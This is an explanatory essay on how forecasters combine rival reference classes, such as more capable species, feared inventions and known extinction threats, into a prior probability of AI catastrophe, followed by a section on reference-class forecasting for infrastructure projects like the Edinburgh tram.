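# Combining Rival Reference Classes into One Prior for AI Catastrophe

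## Why estimates of AI catastrophe start from different comparisons

Forecasters and researchers have published many estimates of the chance that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) will wipe out humanity or damage it beyond recovery. Some are near one in a thousand, and others are above one in two. Because no such catastrophe has ever happened, people usually estimate the chance by looking at how similar past events turned out and adjusting for whatever is special about AI, but they disagree about which events are similar. A forecaster who finds several comparisons plausible can pick one or combine them into a single starting probability. There is more than one defensible way to combine them.

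In the spring of 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who thought the risk from AI was high and 11 who thought it was low. Most of the second group were superforecasters, generalists with a strong record on short-run questions. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes where each side began. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, which makes the rapid extinction of humanity unlikely. The concerned participants began with the fate of animals that met a more intelligent species, such as the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans arrived. Both sides accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about whether the extraordinary claim was that AI would end a species that has lasted for hundreds of thousands of years, or that this species would go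 on living alongside something smarter than itself. At the end of the project, the median sceptic gave a 0.12% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 20%.

Ezra Karger, one of the study's leaders, said in 80,000 Hours' *What superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that it is very hard to find people who state the belief they start from.

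### Terms

A *reference class* is a set of past cases to which a forecaster compares a new case. The *base rate* is the frequency of the outcome within that class. If 3 of 100 past cases ended badly, the base rate is 3%. A *prior* is the probability a person holds before considering the arguments and evidence specific to the case, and a *default* is a prior based on one particular reference class. The sceptics and the concerned participants had different defaults before they discussed how AI systems work.

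An *outside view* forecast uses the record of similar cases, such as how often feared inventions have ended in disaster, while an *inside view* forecast uses the details of the case at hand, such as which goals a training method will instil in an AI system. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the management scholar Dan Lovallo argued in 1993 that, given equal skill, the outside view is "much more likely to yield a realistic estimate". Freitas-Groff (2023) cites them to support his approach in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, which seems to have been the first attempt to collect reference classes for the risk from superhuman AI. He offers his figures as a starting point and expects readers to adjust them.

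A forecaster's starting estimate matters unless the evidence is strong enough to outweigh it. This is easy to see with *odds*, which are a probability divided by its complement, so that 20% is odds of 0.25. To take account of evidence, a forecaster multiplies the odds by the *likelihood ratio*, which is how much more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under another. Suppose two people agree that everything they know about AI is ten times more probable if a catastrophe is coming than if it is not. One starts at 1%, which is odds of about 0.01, and ends at odds of about 0.1, or 9%. The other starts at 50%, which is odds of 1, and ends at odds of 10, or 91%. Their final estimates differ about tenfold even though they agree about the evidence.

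### The reference class problem

An analyst estimating the chance that a particular aircraft will crash could use the record of all aircraft, of aircraft of the same make, or of aircraft flown by the same company in the last ten years. The aircraft belongs to all three classes, and their crash rates differ. Philosophers call the choice among these rates the reference class problem. John Venn observed in 1876 that any single thing has indefinitely many properties and so belongs to indefinitely many classes. Hans Reichenbach, who named the problem, also gave the best-known advice about it in *The Theory of Probability* (1949), which is to use the narrowest class with reliable statistics.

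*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) illustrates the trade-off in this advice with a life insurer who wants to know the chance that a customer, Alice, will die within a year. If the insurer counts only people identical to Alice in every respect, the class is empty. To get enough data, the insurer has to include people who differ from her, which it can do in many ways, each producing a different death rate.

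Reichenbach's rule can also fail to give an answer. In a puzzle that Roth and Tolbert take from the philosophical literature, Alfred attended a rodeo where 99% of the crowd failed to pay. The figure was 10% among former Boy Scouts and 33% among Canadians, and Alfred is both. The rule excludes the 99% figure because former Boy Scouts and Canadians are both narrower groups than the whole crowd. It cannot choose between 10% and 33% because neither group contains the other, and the class that would settle the matter, Canadian former Boy Scouts, contains only Alfred.

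Advanced AI belongs to the class of inventions that many people fear. If its developers succeed, it will also belong to the class of newcomers more capable than the species already here. Neither class contains the other, and their track records are very different. The narrower class of feared inventions that were more capable than their inventors has no past members.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that there is no reference class for existential risk from AI. A car insurer, by contrast, can start with the drivers in one city and narrow the class by age or type of car. Several of the concerned forecasters in the 2023 study, who otherwise have little in common with these two critics, also thought that AI would change the world too radically for base rates to help much. The objection holds if a reference class must consist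 of past events of the same kind. If looser resemblance is enough, there are many classes, but they lead to different estimates.

Alan Hájek's *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007) argues that the problem affects Bayesians, who treat probabilities as degrees of belief, as well as people who think probabilities are frequencies. A Bayesian who requires only that a person's beliefs be consistent with one another escapes the problem, but then has no basis for preferring one consistent prior to another. Most Bayesians also want beliefs to reflect known frequencies, so they have to choose which class to take the frequencies from. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (Höltgen, 2026) makes a similar point with a medical case. Doctors told the actress Angelina Jolie that she had an 87% risk of breast cancer, presumably from statistics on women with a particular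 gene mutation. Doctors who sorted their patients into different categories could have given her a different number, and neither number would be a fact about her alone.

Checking outcomes can partly resolve disagreements between models that make many forecasts. Suppose a hospital has two models that predict which patients will need readmission, and the models disagree about a large group of them. The hospital can check what happened to that group, find at least one model that was wrong about it, and correct that model. Roth and Tolbert show that two equally well-supported models therefore cannot go on disagreeing about a large share of cases. They say explicitly that this does not help with a forecast about a single case, so it cannot settle disagreements about the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100.

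### The candidate classes

Freitas-Groff considers six classes to which superhuman AI might belong:

- More capable species: how often did other species die out, and how much land and food did they lose, after humans or another animal with new abilities arrived?
- Threatening inventions are technologies that an observer at the time could reasonably have feared would end humanity, none of which did.
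- Known extinction threats, such as asteroids, supernovae and biological attacks, are dangers for which researchers have estimated the chance of human extinction on at least some empirical basis.
- States and corporations pool the minds of many people, so they are in a sense already more intelligent than any individual, and they control a large share of the world's resources.
- Current AI systems have a short record of accidents, from which one can try to extrapolate to worse ones.
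- Defective products, such as recalled cars and withdrawn drugs, are relevant if an AI system with the wrong goals is a product with a serious fault.

Each of these comparisons is open to objection. An essay in the magazine Noema, for example, disputes the comparison with species on the grounds that superior intelligence was not the main cause of the extinctions in question. Freitas-Groff himself finds the accident record of current AI systems uninformative about extinction because there have been too few fatal incidents to extrapolate from.

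The classes also differ in what a forecaster can measure with them. From the record of species, a forecaster can estimate both a rate of extinction and a share of resources taken, but states and corporations provide only the share of resources. Freitas-Groff considered treating the disappearance of minority languages, or of self-employment, as a kind of extinction caused by large organisations, but decided against it because those figures capture so much assimilation. For products, he had to decide which defects resemble a catastrophe.

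The sceptics' own default, that the world usually changes slowly, does not appear on the list. Its cases are the many decades in which something might have overturned the world but change was gradual instead. Participants in the 2023 study supported it by citing the pace of economic growth after earlier technologies and past alarms such as the Y2K computer bug. The comparison is usable, but to get a rate from it, a forecaster has to decide what counts as one case, such as a year, a century or a new technology.

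### What the published figures measure

Two people who both give "the risk from AI" may be forecasting different events. Four outcomes are common in the literature.

Extinction, meaning that no humans survive, is the narrowest of these outcomes. Existential catastrophe is broader, and definitions of it vary. Rosenberg and colleagues count extinction and also "unrecoverable collapse", defined as world output staying below $1 trillion a year (in 2022 dollars), or the human population staying below one million, for at least a million years, beginning before 2100. A future in which AI systems hold all the power while billions of people live comfortably with no say over anything would not meet this definition, although many writers on the subject would call it an existential catastrophe.

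*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports on a 2022 forecasting tournament that defined a "catastrophe" as the death of at least a tenth of humanity. That is a much lower bar than extinction, which the organisers asked about separately.

Loss of control, or takeover, need not involve any deaths. Freitas-Groff measures it as the share of resources otherwise available to humans that a superhuman AI would end up controlling, and notes that such a takeover could in theory leave people better off. Some forecasters in the 2023 study also did not think it would necessarily be bad for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future.

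The choice of outcome can change an estimate more than most arguments do. Freitas-Groff's averages run from about 0.03% to 4% for human extinction by 2070, and from about 16% to 26% for the share of human resources under AI control. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* counts 11 events since 1500 that killed at least 1% of the world's population within a decade, which gives a base rate of 2% a year. In the same historical record, the rate falls to 0.2% a year when the threshold is raised to 10% of the population.

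Estimates also depend on how long a period they cover and when it starts. At a steady 2% a year, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 18% over ten years and 64% over fifty. An estimate for "by 2100" includes the possibility that superhuman AI arrives late or never, whereas one for "within fifty years of its invention" assumes that it has arrived. The same person can therefore consistently give a much higher figure for the second than for the first.

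In the 2023 study, the sceptics' estimates varied widely with the outcome and date in question. Their median for existential catastrophe by 2100 was 0.12%. By the same date, it was 7.6% for a broader set of bad outcomes, which added the loss of half the population and a collapse in human well-being. For that broader set over the next thousand years, it was 30%. Someone could correctly quote either 0.12% or 30% as the sceptics' view of AI risk.

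A reader who commented on the 80,000 Hours interview called the tournament's figures outdated and offered a more recent one, 16.2%, from a survey by the research group AI Impacts. The reader described that figure as covering "extinction (or severe disempowerment)". It may be higher because expert opinion had changed, because the survey asked different people, or because it asked about more outcomes, and the number alone is not enough to tell which of these explains the difference.

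Even small changes in wording can change an estimate. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of a die with a star on one side and possibly on three others. If asked how confident they are that a star will come up, a person might answer 1/6, counting only the side they are sure of. The same person might answer 4/6 if asked whether a star could come up.

### The choices in any combination

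Anyone who combines several classes into one prior must choose a rate for each class, a weight for each class based on how well it fits advanced AI, and a rule for combining the weighted rates. The rates must concern the same outcome over the same period, or their average will be meaningless. The rule matters because averaging probabilities and averaging odds, two common rules, can give very different results from the same inputs. Freitas-Groff's priors for human extinction by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how he interpreted and combined his classes.

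## Turning a reference class into a rate

In an exercise published in 2023, Freitas-Groff used reference classes to estimate the chance that a superhuman AI would cause human extinction within its first fifty years. For each class, he collected several figures that might approximate that chance and averaged them, giving less weight to figures that largely repeated one another. This gave him an extinction estimate for every class except states and corporations.

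| Class | What he counted | Fifty-year mean | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| More capable species | Species lost after humans or other newcomers arrived | 6.69% | 0 to 67% |
| Threatening inventions | Feared inventions, none of which ended humanity | 3.94% | 0.61% to 6.33% |
| Defective products | Recalls of cars and meat, safety problems with drugs, and the resulting risk of death | 2.29% | almost 0 to 58.5% |
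| Current AI systems | Deaths in AI incidents, extrapolated to 8 billion | 0.07% | 0 to 0.10% |
| Known extinction threats | Published estimates for asteroids, biological attacks and similar dangers | 0.0054% | 0 to 0.056% |

The highest class mean is more than a thousand times the lowest. Most classes also contain a very wide range of rates, and a few decisions about what to count explain most of that range.

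### More capable species

The highest figures come from the megafauna, large animals such as mammoths. About half of megafauna species, and 67% of genera (the next grouping up from species), died out shortly after humans arrived. A forecaster who simply treated humanity like the megafauna would start at 50% or more.

Freitas-Groff thought this ignored the other intelligent animals that have appeared without doing much harm. There are eight living species of great ape, including humans, and he knew of no extinctions that the other seven had caused. Dividing 50% by eight gives 6.25%, the average loss per great ape species. Dividing the same 50% by the 450 or so primate species gives 0.11%. Counting the same extinctions by genus gives a loss of 67%, which is about 17% when divided by the four genera of great apes.

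It is hard to say which divisor is right. If the chimpanzee's arrival is not the kind of event people worry about with AI, it should not count as a harmless case. Freitas-Groff concedes that the one destructive species is also the most intelligent, which could mean the danger grows with intelligence. On the other hand, most new predators do not wipe out their prey. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* explains that prey evolve defences and a predator's numbers usually collapse when its food runs short.

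The result also depends on which species are counted. Including medium-sized mammals lowers the loss from 50% to 34%. Counting all of today's mammal species, and measuring the share on course to disappear within a century, gives 16%. Humans may not have caused all the extinctions, either. According to *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, about 4% of mammal species would have died out over 40,000 years anyway. The review it relies on attributes most of the Eurasian losses to climate change, but attributes those in Australia and on most islands almost entirely to humans.

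Accounting for geography could also raise the estimate. In the Americas and Australia, where humans arrived suddenly, 62% to 80% of megafauna disappeared, compared with 11% to 26% in Africa and Eurasia. A forecaster who expects AI to arrive suddenly has some reason to use the higher numbers.

The lowest figures in the class are for invasive mammals. Introducing a mammal predator to an island raises a given bird species' chance of extinction by about 0.6 percentage points, and introducing a herbivore does not raise it. Four of the seventeen figures in the class come from treating humans as the only relevant newcomer. Those four account for more than four fifths of the unweighted sum, so the class mean depends mostly on how much weight they get.

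### A rate from a record with no catastrophes

No invention has ended humanity, so the observed frequency of extinction from threatening inventions is zero. *Red teaming existential risk from AI* concludes that any estimate of the existential threat from technology "ought to start from zero". Taken literally, this would mean that no evidence could raise the estimate, because zero odds multiplied by any likelihood ratio are still zero. The record is also too short to justify a rate of zero. If each of nine inventions had a 40% chance of causing extinction, there would still be a 1% chance that none of them did.

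Statisticians call this a zero-numerator problem. The usual Bayesian solution is to start with a probability distribution over the unknown rate and update it as cases come in. The Beta distribution, written Beta(a, b), is a convenient choice and has a mean of a/(a + b). Using it is like having already seen a + b cases, of which a were catastrophes. After n more cases without a catastrophe, the distribution becomes Beta(a, b + n), with a mean of a/(a + b + n).

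Freitas-Groff used Beta(0.5, 0.5), known as the Jeffreys prior, which is equivalent to having seen half a catastrophe in one case. After n harmless inventions, the estimated chance that the next one causes extinction is:

0.5 / (n + 1)

He went through a list of historic inventions and picked out those for which he could construct a story ending in something like extinction. His figures correspond to 81 such inventions, which gives a rate of 0.5/82, or 0.61%. When he grouped the inventions into nine broad categories, the rate was 0.5/10, or 5%. For a third count, he took the share of today's emerging technologies that people plausibly regard as extinction risks and applied it to the past. That implied about seven threatening inventions and a rate of 6.33%.

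The 0.61% figure is per invention and the 5% figure is per category, which explains most of the gap between them. The 81 inventions fall into nine categories, so the average category contains nine inventions. If each invention carries a 0.61% risk, the combined risk for nine is about 5.4%, close to the category figure. The forecaster therefore has to decide whether superhuman AI is more like one invention or a whole category of them.

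The prior matters as much as the count, even among symmetrical, supposedly neutral priors. A uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), treats all rates from 0 to 100% as equally likely. It gives an estimate of 1/(n + 2), which is 9.1% for nine categories, nearly double the Jeffreys figure. Beta(0.05, 0.05) gives about 0.5%.

Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, argue that no prior meant to be neutral really is when the event has never happened. Their example is a new contrast agent, which radiologists give patients before a scan. None of the first 167 patients had a serious reaction. The Jeffreys prior puts the next patient's risk at 0.30%, and the uniform prior puts it at 0.59%. But doctors already knew that the old agent caused a reaction in 0.15% of patients. With a prior based on that knowledge, Winkler and colleagues get 0.022%, less than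 a tenth of the Jeffreys figure. They also point out that symmetrical priors put half their probability on rates above 50%, which is unbelievable for a drug reaction.

It is not much more believable for inventions. Freitas-Groff expects his extinction rate for inventions to be too high, partly because it starts from an even chance and ignores how long humans have existed, so he suggests treating it as an upper bound. A better-informed prior would be preferable. The radiologists based theirs on the old agent, but for AI the information would have to come from another reference class, and people disagree about which one.

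### Extrapolating from smaller disasters

Another way to estimate the chance of something that has never happened is to extrapolate from smaller events. Some of the figures for known extinction threats are calculated this way. The highest, about 1 in 90,000 a year for a bioterrorist attack that kills 8 billion people, comes from assuming that deaths from such attacks follow a power law, in which each doubling of the death toll makes an attack rarer by the same factor. Other figures come from natural science, such as the chance of about 1 in 1.5 million a year, in an average century, that an asteroid more than 10 kilometres wide hits Earth.

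The average across the class is about one in a million a year, or 0.0054% over fifty years. The survival record of humans and related species gives a similar figure for natural risks, a little over one in a million a year. Because Freitas-Groff required some empirical basis, the class excludes most claims about future technologies.

A different curve can give a very different answer. In the data behind *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, disasters that kill ten times as large a share of the population are about ten times rarer. Extending that pattern from 10% of the population to everyone would give a 0.02% chance of extinction a year, or about 1% over fifty years. That is roughly 185 times the mean for known threats. The essay does not extend the pattern that far, and there is good reason not to, since the pattern does not hold for disasters that kill less than 1% of people.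 But the data don't show where it stops holding for larger disasters.

The figure for current AI systems is weaker still. Freitas-Groff fitted several curves to the deaths recorded in a database of AI incidents and used them to estimate the yearly chance of 8 billion deaths. Nine of the twelve results were zero. The other three came from Pareto curves, which allow for very extreme events. None of the curves passed a goodness-of-fit test.

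Product defect rates apply to extinction only if a serious defect in a superhuman AI would kill everyone. Some people believe this, but recall data cannot support it. Manufacturers recalled 58.5% of car models within fifty years of production, but only about 8% for defects that could kill someone. The lowest figure in the class, about 2 in 10 billion, is the estimated chance of dying from unsafe meat.

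### What survivors can infer from survival

The calculation for inventions treats each harmless one as an ordinary observation. But if any had caused extinction, nobody would be left to do the calculation. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) raise this problem for events that would destroy the Earth in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* They argue that the planet's long survival does not show that such events are rare, because observers can only live in places that have escaped them.

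*Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) illustrates the effect with a simple model. A catastrophe occurs with probability P, and humans survive it, or still evolve after it, with probability Q. By Bayes' rule, the chance that surviving humans have a catastrophe in their past is PQ/(1 − P + PQ). If P is 50% and Q is 10%, this is about 9%. Survivors who estimated P from how often such events appeared in their history would greatly underestimate it. For an extinction event, Q is zero, so survivors never find one in their past.

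In the extreme case, the record of inventions would be worthless, because anyone able to look would find no extinctions whatever the true rate. The estimate would then stay at the 50% average of the Jeffreys prior. In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), Thomas accepts that people could never discover some catastrophes in their past, but denies that this biases estimates based on history. One reason to agree is that survival was not guaranteed. If each of 81 inventions had carried a 50% risk of extinction, humanity would almost certainly not have survived, so its survival seems to be evidence of a lower risk. This argument depends largely on whether people may count their own existence as evidence.

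Tegmark and Bostrom avoid the selection effect for some natural disasters by using the ages of planets. If planet-destroying events were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early. The Earth formed relatively late, so they conclude with 99.9% confidence that such events happen at most once in a billion years. Their limit covers only catastrophes with outside causes, so it does not bound the risk from inventions. For recent man-made dangers, Freitas-Groff thinks the selection effect is small because it has had little time to build up. The effect hardly changes the rate for the species class, because the people counting extinctions do not belong to the species that died out.

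### Per event, per decade or per fifty years

Measuring risk per invention instead of per year can change a rate a great deal. For known extinction threats, Freitas-Groff's mean risks are 0.0011% over ten years, 0.0054% over fifty years and 0.12% per event. The per-event figure is higher because it is the risk once the attack has happened or the asteroid has arrived. He recommends the per-event figure to people who think most of the danger from superhuman AI would come soon after its arrival. For current AI systems, the per-invention risk is lower, at about 0.0001% compared with 0.07% over fifty years, which he calls a fluke of the curve fitting.

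Even when everyone agrees to measure risk over time, the size of the time step can affect the answer. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) gives the example of a region that has had no earthquakes for ten years. With a uniform prior, treating the decade as one trial gives a 33% chance of an earthquake in the next decade, while treating it as ten yearly trials gives 48%. The answer approaches 50% as the steps get shorter.

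The two seismologists disagree because they started with different beliefs without noticing. Before seeing any data, the first assigned a 50% chance to an earthquake within a decade. The second assigned a 50% chance to one in the first year alone, which implies a 91% chance over a decade. Sevilla and Erdil propose a rule that does not depend on whether time is divided into years or decades. If an event has not happened for a time T, the chance that it happens within a further time t is t/(T + t).

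This rule could turn the sceptics' default, that the world usually changes slowly, into a number. If humans have existed for 200,000 years without going extinct, the chance of extinction in the next fifty is about 0.025%. But if the relevant period began with nuclear weapons in 1945, it is about 81 years long and the chance is 38%. The result doesn't depend on the time step, but it still depends on the starting date. Sevilla and Erdil warn that the rule performs badly when the observation period is short and there is good reason to expect a long wait, so the 38% deserves little trust.

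Calendar time may be the wrong measure. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* considers using economic growth instead. World output has doubled as many times since 1900 as in the previous nineteen centuries, so if risk followed output, catastrophes should now be far more frequent per decade. The essay does not find this pattern in the data but calls for more analysis.

For more capable species, Freitas-Groff measured time in computations rather than years. Humans took thousands of years to wipe out the megafauna, so if AI worked at the same speed, the species figures based on humans would imply almost no risk within fifty years. He estimated how many computations all human brains had performed by the time of the megafauna extinctions. Then, using a forecast of computing power by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, he estimated a chance of about 25% that AI would perform as many within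 ten years of becoming superhuman. He treated it as certain that AI would do so within fifty years.

Freitas-Groff also gave some weight to the possibility that AI would move no faster than a biological species. The combined mean is 1.64% over ten years, 6.69% over fifty and 8.91% over the whole lifetime of the new arrival. Using only the computational clock would raise the fifty-year figure to 8.91%, while using only the biological clock would put it close to zero. The computational clock rests on the assumption that the damage a species does depends on how much thinking it has done. That is doubtful because hunting and settling new continents also took physical time, and he acknowledges that an AI might need real time to persuade or kill large numbers of people.

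### Three rates to combine

Others have been less willing to attach numbers to historical comparisons. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* gives historical parallels for thirteen ways superintelligent AI could go wrong. These cases can show that a kind of failure is possible, but estimating a rate would also require counting the cases that went well. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) finds no precedents or even close analogies from which to estimate the risk. It turns to experts' guesses, which run from 0% to almost 100%, and to the forecasting site Metaculus, where in March 2026 AI accounted for about 3 percentage points of a 5% chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100. Freitas-Groff's class means are rough, but they cover a much narrower range than the experts' guesses, and readers can see where each one came from.

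Freitas-Groff's figures need some care. He gives a geometric mean for each class as well as an arithmetic one. A single zero would make the geometric mean zero, so he replaced zeros with the smallest non-zero figure in the class. For current AI systems, he replaced nine of the twelve figures. The geometric mean came out at 0.139%, about twice the arithmetic mean and above the listed maximum of 0.104%. The maximum is probably wrong too, since it is identical to the ten-year maximum.

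For extinction, the arithmetic means are safer to use, but they still have problems. The fifty-year mean for species is 6.69% in the summary tables but 8.24% in the detailed section. For the share of the economy that AI might control after fifty years, the arithmetic mean falls outside the listed range.

Suppose a forecaster finds three of the classes plausible and wants one prior for human extinction within fifty years of the arrival of superhuman AI. The starting rates are:

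- More capable species: 6.69%, or odds of about 0.072.
- Threatening inventions: 3.94%, or odds of about 0.041.
- Known extinction threats: 0.0054%, or odds of about 0.000054.

The forecaster leaves out defective products because most defects would not kill anyone, and leaves out current AI systems because the curves do not fit the data.

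## Reference-class forecasting in project management

Planners of railways, roads and other large projects routinely use reference classes, and they have far more data than anyone has about AI. Their method, reference-class forecasting, grew out of research on why people underestimate how long their own projects will take.

### The planning fallacy

Kahneman and Tversky's *Intuitive Prediction* (1977) distinguishes singular information, such as the plot and author of a new novel, from distributional information, such as the sales of other novels. The inside view relies on the first kind and the outside view on the second. Kahneman and Tversky thought people rely on singular information even when it is scarce, and give too little weight to distributional information they already have.

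The *planning fallacy* is the tendency to underestimate the time or cost of a project, even after often seeing similar projects overrun. Wishful thinking is sometimes the reason, but people also make the mistake when they are penalized for it. Kahneman and Tversky attribute it to the habit of thinking through a plan step by step. A building opens on time only if the materials arrive, nobody strikes and the weather holds. Each problem is unlikely, but if ten independent problems each have a 10% chance of happening, the chance of at least one is about 65%. Safety margins are rarely large enough, because planners stay too close to their original estimate.

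Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, retells how Kahneman saw this happen in a team he belonged to, which was writing a curriculum for Israeli high schools. Each member wrote down an estimate of how long the work would take, and the estimates ranged from 18 to 30 months. Someone then asked the team's curriculum expert how long comparable teams had needed from the same stage. He said about 40% had given up, and he could not think of any that had finished in less than seven years. He also thought this team was slightly below average. The team carried on and finished eight years later, and schools rarely used the result. The expert had known the base rate but had not used it in his own estimate.

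Experiments have found the same bias. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo, 2009) describes one in which psychology students predicted when they would finish their theses. They took 55 days on average, 22 more than they had predicted.

### From past cases to a corrected estimate

Kahneman and Tversky proposed a correction in five steps:

1. Choose a class of past cases with known outcomes.
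2. Estimate the average outcome in the class and how widely the outcomes vary.
3. Make an intuitive estimate for the new case.
4. Judge how well such estimates predict outcomes.
5. Move the intuitive estimate towards the class average, and move it further if outcomes are hard to predict.

Suppose an editor thinks a manuscript is among the best 5% of its type. Books of this type sell 5,000 copies on average, and the top 5% sell about 30,000. If the editor's impressions predicted sales perfectly, 30,000 would be the right forecast. If they had nothing to do with sales, the right forecast would be 5,000, however good the manuscript seemed. In between, a simple rule is:

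corrected estimate = class average + r × (intuitive estimate − class average)

Here r is the correlation between past estimates and outcomes. If r is 0.2, the forecast is 10,000 copies. People usually skip this correction, even when they know some statistics.

The first step involves the same trade-off between size and similarity that the life insurer faced with Alice. Kahneman and Tversky suggest that changing the quantity being forecast can make more cases comparable. The costs of developing two unrelated products may have little in common, but the percentage by which each cost exceeds its budget depends on how realistic the planners were.

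In the version of reference-class forecasting that Bent Flyvbjerg developed for the UK Department for Transport, infrastructure planners choose a class of completed projects, work out the distribution of their cost overruns and place the new project in it. They then add a percentage, called an uplift, to the estimated cost. The less risk of exceeding the budget they will accept, the larger the uplift. For example, half of past road projects overran by more than 15%, so a road planner who accepts a 50% risk adds 15%. One who accepts only a 20% risk adds 32%.

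### The Edinburgh tram

The first recorded use of these uplifts was in October 2004, when the engineering firm Ove Arup reviewed the business case for Line 2 of a planned tram network in Edinburgh. The promoters, a company owned by the city council, had estimated a base cost of £255 million. They added 25% for contingency and optimism, for a total of about £320 million. Arup instead applied the uplifts for rail, which came from 46 past projects:

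| Accepted risk of exceeding the budget | Rail uplift | Budget for Line 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | £357 million |
| 20% | 57% | £400 million |
| 10% | 68% | £428 million |

Flyvbjerg reports the first two budgets, and the third is calculated from the same base cost. Arup thought its figures were probably still too low, because the uplifts came from projects at final approval and Line 2 was at an earlier stage.

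Line 2 has no final cost to compare with these budgets, because the city later reorganised the network into phases. The closest comparison uses the final business case of 2007, which budgeted £498 million for a line from the airport to Newhaven. The tram opened three years late, in 2014, on a shorter route, and cost £776 million. Flyvbjerg and Budzier (2018), in *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry*, calculate an overrun of 52% after inflation. The 40% uplift would not have covered this, but a planner who accepted a 20% risk, and so used the 57% uplift, would have had just enough money.

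That may overstate how well the method did. According to Railway Gazette's *Edinburgh tram*, the official inquiry's best estimate of the cost was £835.7 million. Adjusting the 52% overrun to match that cost gives about 64%, which only the 68% uplift would have covered. The full route would have cost even more. But one project in five should exceed the 57% uplift, so a single overrun of this size is weak evidence about whether the distribution was right.

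In 2005 the tram's promoters classified it as "standard civil engineering", a category that contained only three projects, all roads, in the review they relied on. The uplift for that class was 44%, which they reduced to 24% because they thought they were managing the risks well. The available funding was 54% above the base cost, which was enough for the 44% uplift but, as the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry's *Risk and Optimism Bias* points out, not for the 57% rail uplift or the 66% uplift for non-standard projects. The company's risk manager told the inquiry that the non-standard allowance "would just compromise the deliverability of the system".

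By 2007 the promoters had dropped the allowance for optimism. They kept a 15% allowance for risk and said they were 90% confident it would be enough. Based on past rail projects, that level of confidence required an allowance of nearly 70%.

Planners still used their own judgement to choose the reference class and adjust the estimate, although reference-class forecasting is meant to remove that judgement. Flyvbjerg told the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry that planners should adjust an uplift only on hard evidence, such as a team's record of beating the average. He had never seen an adjustment turn out to be justified.

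### Evidence that it works

Kahneman and Tversky said in 1977 that nobody had systematically tested their procedure. Most later tests in infrastructure applied the method to projects whose costs were already known. *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment* (Park, 2021) instead examined forecasts that planners had made in advance. The UK made the method mandatory for major projects in 2003, and Park found that the average overrun fell from 38% before the change to 5% after it. The UK also beat its target probability of finishing projects within budget by 12%, while the United States, where most planners had not adopted the method, fell short by 17%.

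This is encouraging, but the comparison has weaknesses. The government no longer held records of the older projects, so Park took the 38% from a 2002 Treasury review. The two sets of projects may also differ in ways unrelated to forecasting.

A smaller overrun also does not mean a cheaper project. If planners estimate £100 million and the project costs £138 million, the overrun is 38%. An estimate of £131 million would have reduced the overrun to 5% without changing the cost. The forecast would still be more accurate, which is what the method promises. But contractors may spend a larger budget because it is available, which would make the forecast partly self-fulfilling. Park lists this among the standard objections, along with the worry that planners will submit more optimistic estimates if they expect someone else to correct them.

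Another dispute is about whether reference-class forecasting helps when estimates are dishonest. Flyvbjerg thinks it has little potential where planners understate costs on purpose to win funding, unless someone holds them accountable. Kahneman told Park that it can reduce deliberate bias too, if an independent agency does the checking.

Choosing the class remains difficult even with good data. Flyvbjerg and Budzier recommend using statistical tests to decide which projects belong in the class. They found that light rail overran much like other rail, and concluded that a class of light rail alone would throw away useful information. Yet Oxford Global Projects' later *Reference Class Forecast for the York Place to Newhaven Project*, a tram-extension forecast that Budzier led and Flyvbjerg supervised, used only light rail. It started with 152 projects. Region, length and age made no significant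 difference to cost overruns, but new lines overran more than extensions, so the team kept only 89 extension projects.

In the narrower class, the uplift was 17% for a 50% risk of overrun and 57% for a 20% risk. The extension's budget included a contingency of about 26%, which implied a 39% chance of overrun. Under the older rail class, where half of projects overran by more than 40%, the same contingency would probably have been too small. The difference between new lines and extensions was at the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.05), so a slightly different sample could have led to a different class. Failing to find a difference also doesn't show that two groups are alike, especially when each contains only a few projects.

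### Choosing a class by its forecasting record

With enough data, a forecaster can choose a reference class by checking how well it would have predicted past outcomes. *Distributional Reference Class Forecasting of Corporate Sales Growth With Multiple Reference Variables* (Theising, 2024) does this for company sales growth. Analysts often compare a company with others in its industry, but they could also use companies of similar size, profitability or past growth. Theising tested many ways of defining the class on records of 21,808 US firms from 1950 to 2019.

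To forecast a firm's growth over the next three years, the method selects earlier firms that resembled it on the chosen variables. It ranks the candidates on each variable, adds up the differences in rank between each candidate and the firm, and keeps the closest ones. A class must have at least 20 members. The forecast is the distribution of growth those members went on to achieve.

Theising then repeated the exercise for past years and recorded where each actual outcome fell in its forecast distribution. If the forecasts are well calibrated, each tenth of the distribution should contain a tenth of the outcomes. The definitions whose results came closest to this pattern ranked highest. Past sales growth and past operating margins were particularly useful. Compressing a larger set of variables, including balance-sheet and stock-market figures, into a few combined ones improved the results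 by 38% to 71%, depending on the forecast horizon.

This kind of test, called a backtest, needs a lot of data. Each one used between 100,000 and 300,000 forecasts, depending on the settings. It also assumes that the chosen variables affect growth in much the same way over time. If that relationship changes, a reference class that used to produce good forecasts may stop doing so.

Even then, a class containing every firm could be well calibrated on average but give almost no useful information about a particular firm. Another problem is that the ten-year classes leave out many firms that disappeared, since only about 48% of the observations have a sales figure ten years later.

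### What carries over to AI

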